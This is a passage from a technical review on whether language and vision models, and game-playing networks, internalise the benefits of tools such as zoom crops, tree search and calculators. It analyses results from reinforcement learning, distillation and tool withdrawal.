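A tool can also help to write the training questions, so that the student never sees a trace. *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He et al., 2026) does this with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. Software picks out objects in small regions, for instance those covering less than a tenth of the image. Larger models look at an enlarged crop, write questions about its details and answer them, and the researchers keep the questions on which the answers largely agree. The student gets the same question with the whole image and a box drawn around the region, and reinforcement learning trains it to give the larger models' answer. At test time, the student gets the image without the box and answers without zooming.

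The student benefits from the tool only through the teachers' answers, which are more reliable because the teachers had a closer view. The student has to learn to find the same detail in the full image.

Training on 74,000 questions raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 11 tests from 62.9% to 68.1%. On four of these tests, all involving fine detail, the model averaged 76.5% without a zoom tool and 79.1% with one before training. After training, it averaged 81.9% without the tool. Wei and colleagues take this as a direct sign that the model internalized the tool's benefits. However, the model that used the zoom tool had not been trained on the 74,000 questions, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of training.

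Another of their tests gives a rough estimate of the retained share. On ZoomBench, a benchmark they built, they gave models either the full image or the relevant crop, which works like a zoom tool that always picks the right place. The untrained model scored 37.9% on full images, and the trained model scored 58.1% on full images and 73.4% on crops. Training therefore raised the full-image score by 20.2 points, which is about 57% of the 35.5-point gap between the untrained model's score on full images and the trained model's score on crops. The test favours the trained model because ZoomBench questions come from the same procedure as the training questions, followed by human checking.

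### Separating the tool from the teacher

To measure what a tool contributed, researchers need a second student whose teacher has no tool but writes the same amount of training material for the same kind of task. Wei and colleagues come closest to this control. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training questions, they compared students whose teachers saw crops with a student whose teacher saw only full images. The table gives the average over the six tests they used, both with and without their own ZoomBench.

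| What the teacher saw | Average of six tests | Average without ZoomBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| Full image | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Crop, no box for the student | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Crop, box drawn for the student | 70.9 | 74.5 |

The student gains 6.0 points in total over six tests. A teacher with no zoom tool accounts for 2.0 of these, letting the teacher zoom adds 1.1, and drawing the box adds 2.9. The tool's share of the gain is between 1.1 and 4.0 points, depending on how much of the box's effect counts as the tool's. The box carries information from the tool because it marks the region that the tool enlarged, but it also makes questions clearer, since "What colour is the hat?" has no single answer in a crowd. Without ZoomBench, zooming alone adds only about a quarter of a point, and most of the advantage comes from showing the student where to look.

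Ordinary training data did nearly as well on the other tests. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on 55,000 questions from an existing human-curated dataset. Its average score over ten tests (again without ZoomBench) rose by 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 points after training on their own 74,000 questions. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that practice with a similar image tool improved tool-free accuracy no more than practice without it.

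The evidence in SpatialCLI is stronger. On SpatialCLI-Bench without tools, the full method beat training on answers alone and reinforcement learning that never involved a tool by 20 points each. Labels and practice do not explain this gap, though its size is approximate because the runs used different amounts of training.

Most of the 20 points probably came from the tools' measurements rather than from the ability of Qwen3.5, which rewrote the traces, to interpret images. Qwen3.5 scores 79.8% on SpatialCLI-Bench with the tools but 40.9% without them, which is below the score of the student trained only on answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because Qwen3.5 was given the correct answer when it wrote the final reasoning, and a model given the answer can sometimes explain an image better than it could otherwise.

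A cleaner test would give Qwen3.5 the correct answers but no tool results, have it rewrite the same tasks, and then train a student on that text. The run on reasoning without tool evidence, which ended at 45.0%, may come close to this. Zhou and colleagues call that reasoning "ungrounded", which doesn't specify which model wrote it. If Qwen3.5 wrote it, the low score is strong evidence that the tools made the difference, but if the untrained student did, the score shows only that a model gains little from copying its own weak reasoning.

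## How much of a search a game-playing network can absorb

Board games allow cleaner measurements than vision tools or calculators. The tool is a tree search, a program that tries out sequences of moves to find the first move that leads to the best positions. It adds only computation, because the rules and the current position already determine the best move. A neural network guides the search, and researchers can switch the search off and let the network choose moves alone.

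The Elo rating is a common scale for playing strength. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Only differences between ratings matter, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, a way of training a network on the results of its own search. The network is the apprentice and the search is the expert. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, as an example of the same approach. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before it, the cycle has four steps:

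1. The network reads a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A tree search uses those outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays whole games against itself this way, recording the search's preferences at every move and the eventual winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both, and the improved network guides the next round of searches.

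In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steers the search first toward moves with high P, then toward moves it has rarely visited. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path.

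The visit counts become the training target. The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, v the predicted result, πₐ the search's probability for move a and pₐ the network's. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but the search spends 320, 1,200 and 80 of its visits on them, or 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The middle term is then 1.39, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network matched the search exactly. As in the privileged self-distillation of Cui and colleagues, the teacher is the same network with the tool's help.

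### AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off

Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as "its own teacher", because it started from random play and used no human games. The larger of two versions trained for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues then rated it against earlier programs, giving each five seconds per move, and also rated its network playing without search.

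| Player | Search | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's network alone came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, so it should score about 37% against it. AlphaGo Fan ran its search on 176 graphics processors, while the network needed a single pass per move. The weights had evidently absorbed much of what once took a search. AlphaGo Zero's network also had a better design, however, so the result doesn't reflect absorption alone. In a separate test with the search on, two changes to the architecture each added about 600 points.

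The remaining 2,130 points still required search. With a gap that large, the formula predicts that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. That figure should not be taken literally, but the network would practically never win without search.

The retained share is not much use here because it depends on the rating of the untrained network, which plays at random, and ratings that low mean little. The share would be 59% if random play rated 0 and 70% if it rated −2,000. Silver and colleagues also had no matched network that learned from self-play without search, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of the network's skill came from the search and how much it would have gained from playing millions of games anyway.

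The gap between the network and the search can persist even while the network keeps learning, because each time the network learns some of the search's choices, it also makes the next search stronger.

### Chess with a fixed teacher

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16, which stayed the same throughout training. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. The transformers learned to predict these estimates. To play, the model evaluates each legal move once and chooses the best, so it looks only one move ahead.

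Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method. The table gives ratings from one tournament.

| System | Network, single pass | Network, one evaluation per legal move | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer, with Stockfish as its teacher | – | 2,299 | 2,711 |

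The transformer finished 412 Elo points below its teacher, so the teacher should score about 91% in games between them. AlphaZero and Leela lose a similar amount, 478 and 440 points, when they evaluate each move once instead of running 400 simulations.

The transformer also reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs there. They suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games that a program would continue, the two pools of players have poorly matched ratings, and programs exploit tactical mistakes more reliably. The rating against programs better indicates how far the transformer is from Stockfish in strength.

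Models with more parameters played better, with ratings of 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299 for 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. A longer search by the teacher did not clearly help. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a nine-million-parameter model on estimates from searches of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, it solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of 1,000 puzzles. At that size, the limit seems to be what the student can learn.

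The form of the training target mattered much more. With equal numbers of training examples, models that learned Stockfish's evaluations rated about 250 to 260 points above a model that learned only its best move. Ruoss and colleagues think the best move alone carries too little information. Part of the difference may arise because the evaluating models examine every legal move before playing, while the best-move model chooses in a single pass.

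The transformer fails in four recognizable kinds of position:

- **Repetition.** A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the input contains only the current board. The model cannot know that it is repeating itself.
- **Won games.** Every forced checkmate has the same label, a 100% chance of winning. The model may switch between winning plans and never finish. In one game it passed over a mate in three for a mate in five.
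- **Tactics.** Most of its losses to other programs came from one blunder that the opponent could refute by calculation.
- **Unfamiliar openings.** In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces, the nine-million-parameter model fell from 2,054 to 1,539 against programs.

The network's input lacks the information needed to detect repetition, so a better imitation of Stockfish's evaluations would not fix that failure. A search is more likely to help with the other failures, because it can calculate from any legal position, familiar or not. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the trouble with finishing won games by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, so their "searchless" player did use a little search.

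### Newer chess networks

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap with a design that treats each square of the board as a token. They trained a 191-million-parameter network on games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. The network rated 2,374 with a single pass and 2,466 when it evaluated every move, on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' largest model at 2,299. The single pass used about one fifty-sixth of the older model's computation. So part of the shortfall in 2024 came from the older network's design, but 2,466 is still well below the 2,858 that Leela reached with search in the earlier tournament.

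*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network, playing without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) identify it as the network they study, which Monroe and colleagues released. They avoid the word "grandmaster", noting that none of these networks has played under classical time controls, which would be necessary to settle a claim of grandmaster strength.

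Miłosz and colleagues also measured how the network copes with longer calculations. It had to play every move of a forced checkmate correctly.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The extra chances to go wrong in longer puzzles explain only part of the decline. If a mate in five becomes an ordinary mate in four after the right first move, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same estimate gives 83% for the first move of a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. The network has absorbed short calculations almost completely but longer ones only partly.

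A network sometimes fails even though it already has the relevant knowledge. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the moves that an earlier Leela network favoured at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move and the final layers replaced it with a safer one. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on those positions, the winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on the search results would have taught the network the right answer.

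They then altered the network's internal activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of puzzles it solved without search rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. By the definitions used earlier, a search that solves one of these additional puzzles partly elicits a capability instead of supplying it. But puzzles favour sacrifices, and better puzzle scores need not mean better play. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points.

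Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is a poor way to train a network to play without one, because visit counts only roughly indicate the best move for a player who cannot search, and the training games come from a stronger player who reaches different positions. They continued training with self-play in which neither side searched. The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points, though they warn that picking the best of many runs overstates the gain. Training lasted only about 2,000 steps, so the approach may be capable of more.

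Training the network to predict more of the future may work better. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trained a model to predict future moves as well as the next one. Its rating was 653 points higher than that of a model that predicted only the next move, and 542 points higher than that of a player using 100 search simulations. However, this result used only 10,000 training games, and the search was weak, rating only 111 points above the next-move model.

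The gap also depends on how much search the researchers allow. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network was rated 1,658 alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, a gap of 1,593 points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 of those points. A much smaller network distilled from the first one reached 2,697 with 10,000 searches per move, over 1,000 points above the larger network playing alone.

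### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the networks' size and the length of training. Jones tested saved versions of the networks on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is roughly one position examined.

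Training with ten times as much compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15 for the same playing strength, down to a minimum of a single-node search. If every node takes the same compute, a player that needed 512 nodes would need about 34 with ten times the training compute, and two or three with a hundred times. Reducing the search to a single node would take about 200 times the original training compute.

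Jones had expected a little computation at play time to replace a lot of training, and so was surprised that the two could replace each other so evenly. A search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. But training is done once, whereas the search has to run again at every move.

Most of the training compute in this method goes to search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a study of Connect Four and Pentago, excludes network updates from its count of training compute because generating games by search uses far more. Jones's rate is therefore largely the rate at which search during training can be exchanged for search during the game.

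The exchange rate compares training and search at a fixed playing strength, so it does not imply that search becomes useless. A network with more training can reach a given rating without search, but search can still make it stronger until its play is close to perfect. On a 9×9 Hex board, Jones's best players matched a program that plays perfectly. In chess and Go, a network alone is much further from perfect play, so search can improve it more.

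### What carries over to language models

A language model could plausibly also absorb a tool's skill over repeated rounds of training and still perform better with the tool. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a reasoning model also guides a kind of search, over possible chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning trains the model on the successful chains. The last stage of SpatialCLI, in which the student learned from its own rewritten traces, resembles one round of expert iteration. More rounds might raise the student's score without tools again but still leave it below its score with tools.

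How long a gap lasts between a model with a tool and the same model without it should depend on the tool. A calculator returns the same product whichever model calls it, so a model that learned to multiply reliably would close that gap permanently. A tree search, however, improves with the network that guides it. A code interpreter is more like a search, because a better model writes better programs for it to run.

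The rates of absorption are much less likely to carry over to language models. A game program has a perfect simulator, so it can try any move, see exactly which position follows and take the move back. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Few tools give a language model such complete feedback, and many useful tasks have no final answer that a program can check.

Game programs can also make as much training data as their developers can pay for. Ruoss and colleagues had 15.3 billion evaluations, while Zhou and colleagues had about 42,000 successful traces for their last stage. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a trace contains far more text than a chess evaluation and language models begin with broad knowledge. Still, in Ruoss and colleagues' experiments, models with seven million or more parameters overfit even with 17 million evaluations.

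The chess networks use all their weights for one narrow task, while a language model has to fit each absorbed skill alongside everything else it does. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words, although a specialized network with 270 million parameters plays strongly without writing out any reasoning.

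## What reinforcement learning with tools does to performance without them

The game programs train the network to imitate the search. Most reinforcement learning with tools only rewards the model for correct answers, which it may use a tool to reach, and doesn't specifically reward it for managing without the tool. Any skill it absorbs is therefore a side effect, and studies seem to disagree about whether this happens. One found that, when tested without the tool, models trained with it were about as accurate as models trained without it. Two found signs that models keep some of the tool's benefit after it is removed, and another found losses in tool-free performance in two of three model families. Nearly all of this work uses vision models with a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, so there is much less evidence on calculators, code and search.

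### How much of the improvement is practice

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion) on about 15,000 questions, most of them about high-resolution images. Only Qwen3-VL had already been trained with a zoom tool. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for zooming. They tested 21 checkpoints of each model, with and without the tool, on six benchmarks about small details in large images.

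They split the tool gap into four terms, one for each way the two tests can disagree about a question. The table uses an invented model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. "Schema" refers to the tool's description in the prompt, which can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool.

| Term | Without the tool | With the tool available | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
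| Call gain | Wrong | Calls the tool, right | +10 |
| Schema gain | Wrong | Makes no call, right | +2 |
| Call harm | Right | Calls the tool, wrong | −4 |
| Schema harm | Right | Makes no call, wrong | −1 |

The gap is 10 + 2 − 4 − 1 = 7 points, so the model scores 67 with the tool available. Each term is a product of three probabilities. For call gain,

call gain = P(fails alone) · P(calls | fails alone) · P(right | calls, fails alone)

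If the model calls the tool on half of its 40 failures and gets half of those right, call gain is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10. If practice then cuts the failures from 40 to 20 and the other two factors stay the same, call gain halves to 0.05, even though the model uses the tool as well as before.

Something like this happened to Qwen3-VL, whose call gain fell throughout training. On questions it failed alone, its success rate when it called the tool stayed flat. On Qwen2.5-VL, call gain rose early, then levelled off. The harm terms shrank on both models, mainly call harm on Qwen3-VL and schema harm on Qwen2.5-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist with the tool more than to master it.

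The researchers also looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with the tool available. The model made no call on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. It called the tool on the other 99 questions, but 52 of the crops missed the right part of the image, and another 37 showed what was needed but the model still answered wrongly. Because the model got so little out of the tool on these questions, it had little to absorb from it.

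The study's best-known figure comes from a simpler calculation. Ma and colleagues add up how far tool-free accuracy was from its starting value throughout training, and do the same for the tool gap. The tool's share is the gap's total divided by the sum of both totals. If tool-free accuracy were on average 10 points above its starting value and the gap 3 points away from its own, the share would be 3/13, or 23%. The actual shares were 30% for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, so at least 70% of the measured change was in tool-free accuracy.

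Tool-free accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the tool, so this 70% is not evidence of internalization. If the zoom tool had returned only blank images, practice on 15,000 questions would still have improved the models, and most of the change would still have been counted as tool-free ability. In the matched runs described earlier, tool-free accuracy rose about as much after training without the tool as after training with it. The models appear to have started at 48.4% and 53.0% without the tool. Training without it raised these scores by 16.0 and 14.8 points, compared with 15.2 and 15.1 for training with it. The two curves were almost two points apart at a typical checkpoint, so neither difference means much.

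Ma and colleagues ran the comparison to check that the tool-free test was a fair reference, and they don't claim that the models absorbed the tool. But Cui and colleagues cite the 70% among findings that, in their view, suggest tools can act as scaffolds for building visual ability. Another finding on their list points away from absorption. They report that *Thinking with Tools, Not with Pixels* (2026) replaced the returned crops with text placeholders and got results comparable to full training. If so, the model was learning little from the crops themselves.

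### Signs that something stays behind

Cui and colleagues also tracked the tool gap in matched runs they carried out before developing their method for withdrawing tools. For the tool-trained models, the gap peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and later fell to 3.6. They assume that tool-free accuracy was catching up, because the overall score kept rising as the gap shrank. That reasoning holds until the score peaked at 0.76. The score then declined, and the gap could have narrowed during that decline without any improvement in tool-free accuracy.

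Their figures also give a rough estimate of accuracy without the tools. If the score and the gap refer to the same questions, the tool-trained models' final accuracy without tools was below about 0.72 (0.76 − 0.036). The models that had no tools in this training reached 0.72, so on average the tool-trained models probably had no advantage once they lost their tools.

The stronger sign of absorption is the internalization rate, which peaked at about 19% near step 163 and fell to 14%, well above the noise floor of 2%. That floor is probably too low because it comes from questions whose crucial detail disappears when the model shrinks the image. Both models rarely solve these, so they seldom disagree about them. The 14% comes from questions that both models have some chance of solving, where two runs could easily disagree by luck. Comparing the four tool-free runs with one another would give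 a fairer floor.

The fall from 19% to 14% is also ambiguous. Cui and colleagues interpret it as a sign that accidental internalization is unstable, but the rate could fall even if the tool-trained model had forgotten nothing. The rate includes only questions that the matched models miss, and those models were still improving.

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, studied a model that stopped using its tool during training. They started from Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL already trained to zoom, and trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions about depth, height and orientation in photographs. Before this training, Mini-o3 scored 54.5% on 3DSRBench, the test they used. The table shows five versions of the run. "Tool use" is the share of training attempts with at least one zoom, and it began at about 20% in every version that allowed zooming.

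| Training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for correct answers only | 2% | 59.2% |
| The same, with zooming banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Reward for correct answers, plus encouragement to vary | 3% | 62.9% |
| The same, with zooming banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The model in the first row had almost stopped zooming by the end of training, yet it finished 1.1 points ahead of the model that could not zoom. Kim and colleagues see the early zooms as scaffolding, meaning that they helped the model learn and the benefit remained after the zooming had mostly stopped.

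The 1.1-point difference is weak evidence. It appears to come from one run of each kind, and Ma and colleagues' matched runs differed by more than that at a typical checkpoint. The model that scored 59.2% also still had the tool during the test. If it zoomed on 2% of the questions and a little over half of those zooms corrected a wrong answer, the tool itself would explain the whole difference. Both models had also learned to zoom before the experiment, so the ban took away a habit the second model already had. That disruption could lower its score even if the models learn nothing from zooming.

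The last two rows are better evidence. The encouragement to vary is a term in the objective that rewards the model for keeping its choice of next token uncertain. Its weight at step t is 0.03 · max(0.9 − Hₜ, 0), where Hₜ is the current entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, so the term acts only when entropy falls below 0.9. With this term, the version with the tool available beat the version banned from using it by 5.1 points. Occasional zooms can't explain a gap that large unless the model zoomed far more often in the test than in training. The banned model did no better with the term than without it, so variety alone didn't help either. Applying the term for only the first 60 steps still produced a score of 62.5%.

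Kim and colleagues also measured how much the models varied which parts of an image they cropped. Partway through training, they sampled 50 attempts per question and scored the overlap between crops from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.55 with the ordinary reward, 0.56 with the tool bonus and 0.49 with the extra term. The bonus roughly tripled the number of crops, but they were mostly of the same parts of the image. The model trained with the extra term, which ended up performing best, cropped more varied parts.

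The zooming model may have learned which parts of a scene matter in questions about space, which would help it even at normal magnification. This benefit is different from learning to do what the tool does, but it would still count as internalization by the definition used here if it appears in repeated runs and in a test with the tool switched off.

### When tool training lowers tool-free accuracy

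Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, provide the widest comparison, with three model families, a version of each trained without the tool, and tests both with and without it. Their tool-trained models all received some reward for zooming:

- The "curiosity" reward gives a bonus for zooming when the model zooms in fewer than 30% of its attempts at a question.
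- The "conditional" reward adds a small bonus to correct answers that used the tool.
- The researchers' own "contrastive" reward depends on how useful the crop was. After a correct answer, software swaps in a crop of a different region and computes how probable the model's closing text would be with each. The basic reward is log(2P / (P + P′)), where P is the probability with the real crop and P′ the probability with the substitute. It is zero if the crop made no difference.

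The table gives the average accuracy after this training and the range across the three rewards. The last two rows are from an artificial test that uses grids of small pictures, in which a chihuahua's face looks much like a blueberry muffin. The model has to name the picture in a given cell or find the only muffin.

| Model and test | Trained without the tool | Trained with it, tested without | Trained with it, tested with |
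| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, four general benchmarks | 72.6 | 73.4 to 73.7 | 74.3 to 75.4 |
| InternVL 3.5, the same | 65.3 | 61.4 to 65.1 | 67.0 to 72.1 |
| Gemma 4, the same | 65.6 | 62.8 to 65.5 | 67.7 to 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, name one cell | 79.0 | 76.7 to 78.7 | 78.7 to 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, find the muffin | 63.8 | 54.3 to 60.6 | 63.0 to 70.8 |

On the general benchmarks, every version of Qwen2.5-VL trained with the zoom tool beat the version trained without it, even when neither could zoom. Helm and Gurevych suggest that the tool-trained models had seen longer attempts, in which they had to say where things were in the image, and that the weights retained what the models learned from this. But in the same comparison, every tool-trained version of InternVL and Gemma did worse than the version trained without the tool, and Helm and Gurevych describe the benefit as specific to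 Qwen2.5-VL.

The gain may depend on the reward setting and the task. The researchers tried six settings of their contrastive reward on Qwen2.5-VL, including the one they chose. Four of the six gave a lower tool-free score than training without the tool, though one was only just lower. On both grid tasks, every tool-trained Qwen2.5-VL did worse without the tool than its counterpart trained without it. The gain of about one point on the general benchmarks is also small compared with the effect of training without the tool, which raised the model's score from 57.6% to 72.6%.

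A model that scores lower than the matched model may have learned less rather than lost any ability. In one case, though, training left Qwen2.5-VL worse at working alone than it had been at the start, which is tool dependence in the full sense. On eight-by-eight grids, it found the muffin 56.8% of the time before any of this training. After training with the conditional reward, it found the muffin 69.5% of the time with the tool but only 38.8% without it. The test has 400 questions, so a fall of 18 points is far too large to be chance.

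The researchers then trained the same model on a second set of questions with no reward for zooming. Its tool-free score on these grids recovered to 63.3%, and it kept its skill with the tool, scoring 72.5%. But the second set consists of hard questions about small details, so the new questions may have contributed as much to the recovery as the change of reward did.

### Calling a tool that the model does not need

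A model can also often call a tool on problems it can solve without one. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) call this tool overuse in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They gave 16 language models the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, first without tools and then with them. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools. When tools were available, the models averaged about 0.9 tool calls per simple problem. With tools, accuracy fell by 3.3 points for the models trained by reinforcement learning to use them and by 14.5 points for general open models, the latter largely because of two Llama models.

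Part of that fall probably comes from how the problems were sorted. If the model was lucky in its first eight attempts at a problem, that problem lands in the simple group, and its score will tend to drop in any second test, with or without tools. Scores on the complex problems will tend to rise for the same reason.

Zeng and colleagues also report that the models trained for tool use called tools 65% more often on simple problems than the general open models did. Nearly all of the difference comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which made 3.1 calls per problem. The other three averaged 0.87, almost the same as the general models' 0.86.

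None of this measures whether tool training made the models worse at solving problems without tools. ReTool-32B solved 98.1% of its simple problems without tools, but the researchers had chosen those problems because the model could solve them. Detecting tool dependence would require comparing the trained model with the same model before training, or with a matched model trained without tools, on one fixed set of problems. Overuse is still a reason to expect dependence, because if a model calls a tool in every attempt, reinforcement learning has no unaided attempts to reinforce.

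Zeng and colleagues blame overuse of tools partly on rewards that depend only on the final answer. They found that the number of tool calls kept rising during such training. The model in *Diversity Over Frequency* had the same kind of reward but almost stopped calling tools. The two results are compatible if the reward favours whichever approach succeeds more often. Tool calls would then increase for arithmetic, where running code is reliable, and decrease for judging which of two objects is farther away, because zooming in seldom settles the question.

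Zeng and colleagues tested a remedy that gives correct answers a higher reward when they use fewer tool calls. It cut calls by 66.7% in a seven-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. The models may have absorbed some of the skill the tools supplied, but they may equally have stopped making calls they never needed.

*AutoTIR* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed both the reward and the training questions. Its seven-billion-parameter model can search or run code. A tenth of the reward depends on the choice of tool, with 1 for a suitable call and −1 for the wrong tool, such as a search on a mathematics problem. The rest depends on the answer. The training questions included some that the model could already answer without searching, and general instructions for which any choice about tools is allowed.

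*AutoTIR* raises the concern that tool training damages ordinary language skills, but its results make narrow training seem a likelier cause of the damage than tools. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the original model met 67.7% of the requirements. Search-R1, the search model of Jin and colleagues, met 14.6%, and a model trained to run code met 13.1%. SimpleRL-Zero and Eurus-2, which learned mathematics by reinforcement learning without any tool, also scored low, at 7.8% and 20.5%. The *AutoTIR* model, which had practised following instructions during its training, met 51.0%.

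### Why the results differ

The disagreement is mostly about a small effect. Training raised tool-free accuracy by about 15 points in both studies that measured it against a matched run. Having the tool during training usually changed the result by less than four points in either direction. The remaining questions are why the tool helps in some cases and hurts in others, and why its effect is occasionally large.

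Prior exposure to a tool affects how a model's calls to it develop, but does not predict how well the model performs without the tool after training. Qwen2.5-VL had no experience with zooming before Ma and colleagues' study or Helm and Gurevych's, and it ended 0.8 points below its matched run in the first and about 1 point above it in the second. Differences this small could easily come from the training data or chance.

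The effect of model strength is just as hard to judge. Of Helm and Gurevych's three models, Qwen2.5-VL scored highest after training without the tool, and it was the only one that benefited from training with it. But the model families differ in much more than strength, and Qwen2.5-VL's performance dropped on the grids.

Rewards for calling the tool explain more of the results. Ma and colleagues gave no such reward and found practically no effect. In Helm and Gurevych's comparison, every tool-trained model was rewarded for calling, and most ended behind the models not trained with tools. The clearest loss followed the conditional reward, under which the model learned to zoom exactly once per question and so got almost no practice at answering without the tool. On InternVL, however, performance fell only 0.2 points with the conditional reward and 3.9 with the contrastive one. Training one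 model with and without a bonus for calling, then testing both versions without the tool, would separate the effect of the reward from that of the tool.

Whether tool calls become rarer during training probably matters for the same reason. A model that gradually stops zooming, as Kim and colleagues' best model did, spends the later part of its training answering without the tool, which a model that zooms every time never has to do.

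Finally, a tool-free test can make a model look more dependent on a tool than it is if the prompt still describes the tool, because the description alone lowers accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, apparently before training, Qwen3-VL scored 8.2 points higher with the tool than without it when the tool-free prompt did not mention the tool, and 21.2 points higher when it did. Qwen2.5-VL scored 6.2 points lower with the tool in the first comparison and 0.4 points lower in the second, so the tool looks harmful in one and almost neutral in the other.

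Helm and Gurevych removed the tool's description from the system prompt for their tool-free tests, so the drop in performance is not an obvious case of this. But in training and testing, they also added a line to every question saying that the model could zoom in to look closer. They don't specify whether they left this line out of the tool-free tests. If it stayed, some of the apparent dependence may come from asking the model to consider a tool it no longer had.

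## Withdrawing the tool during training

A model that can call a tool throughout training never has to do the task without it. In tool withdrawal, developers make the tool available at the start of training, then less and less often, until the model trains without it. Early on, the tool makes correct attempts common enough for the model to learn from them. By the end, the model can earn rewards only by doing the task without the tool.

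Withdrawing the tool during training can prevent dependence, so that the model does as well alone as one that never had the tool. The model has internalized the skill only if it does better than that. The evidence that withdrawal prevents dependence is much stronger than the evidence that it produces internalization.

### A calculator that fades out

A student project at Stanford University tried withdrawing the tool on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, the player can make 98 by adding 44, 19 and 35. The students used a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. Training masked the calculator's output.

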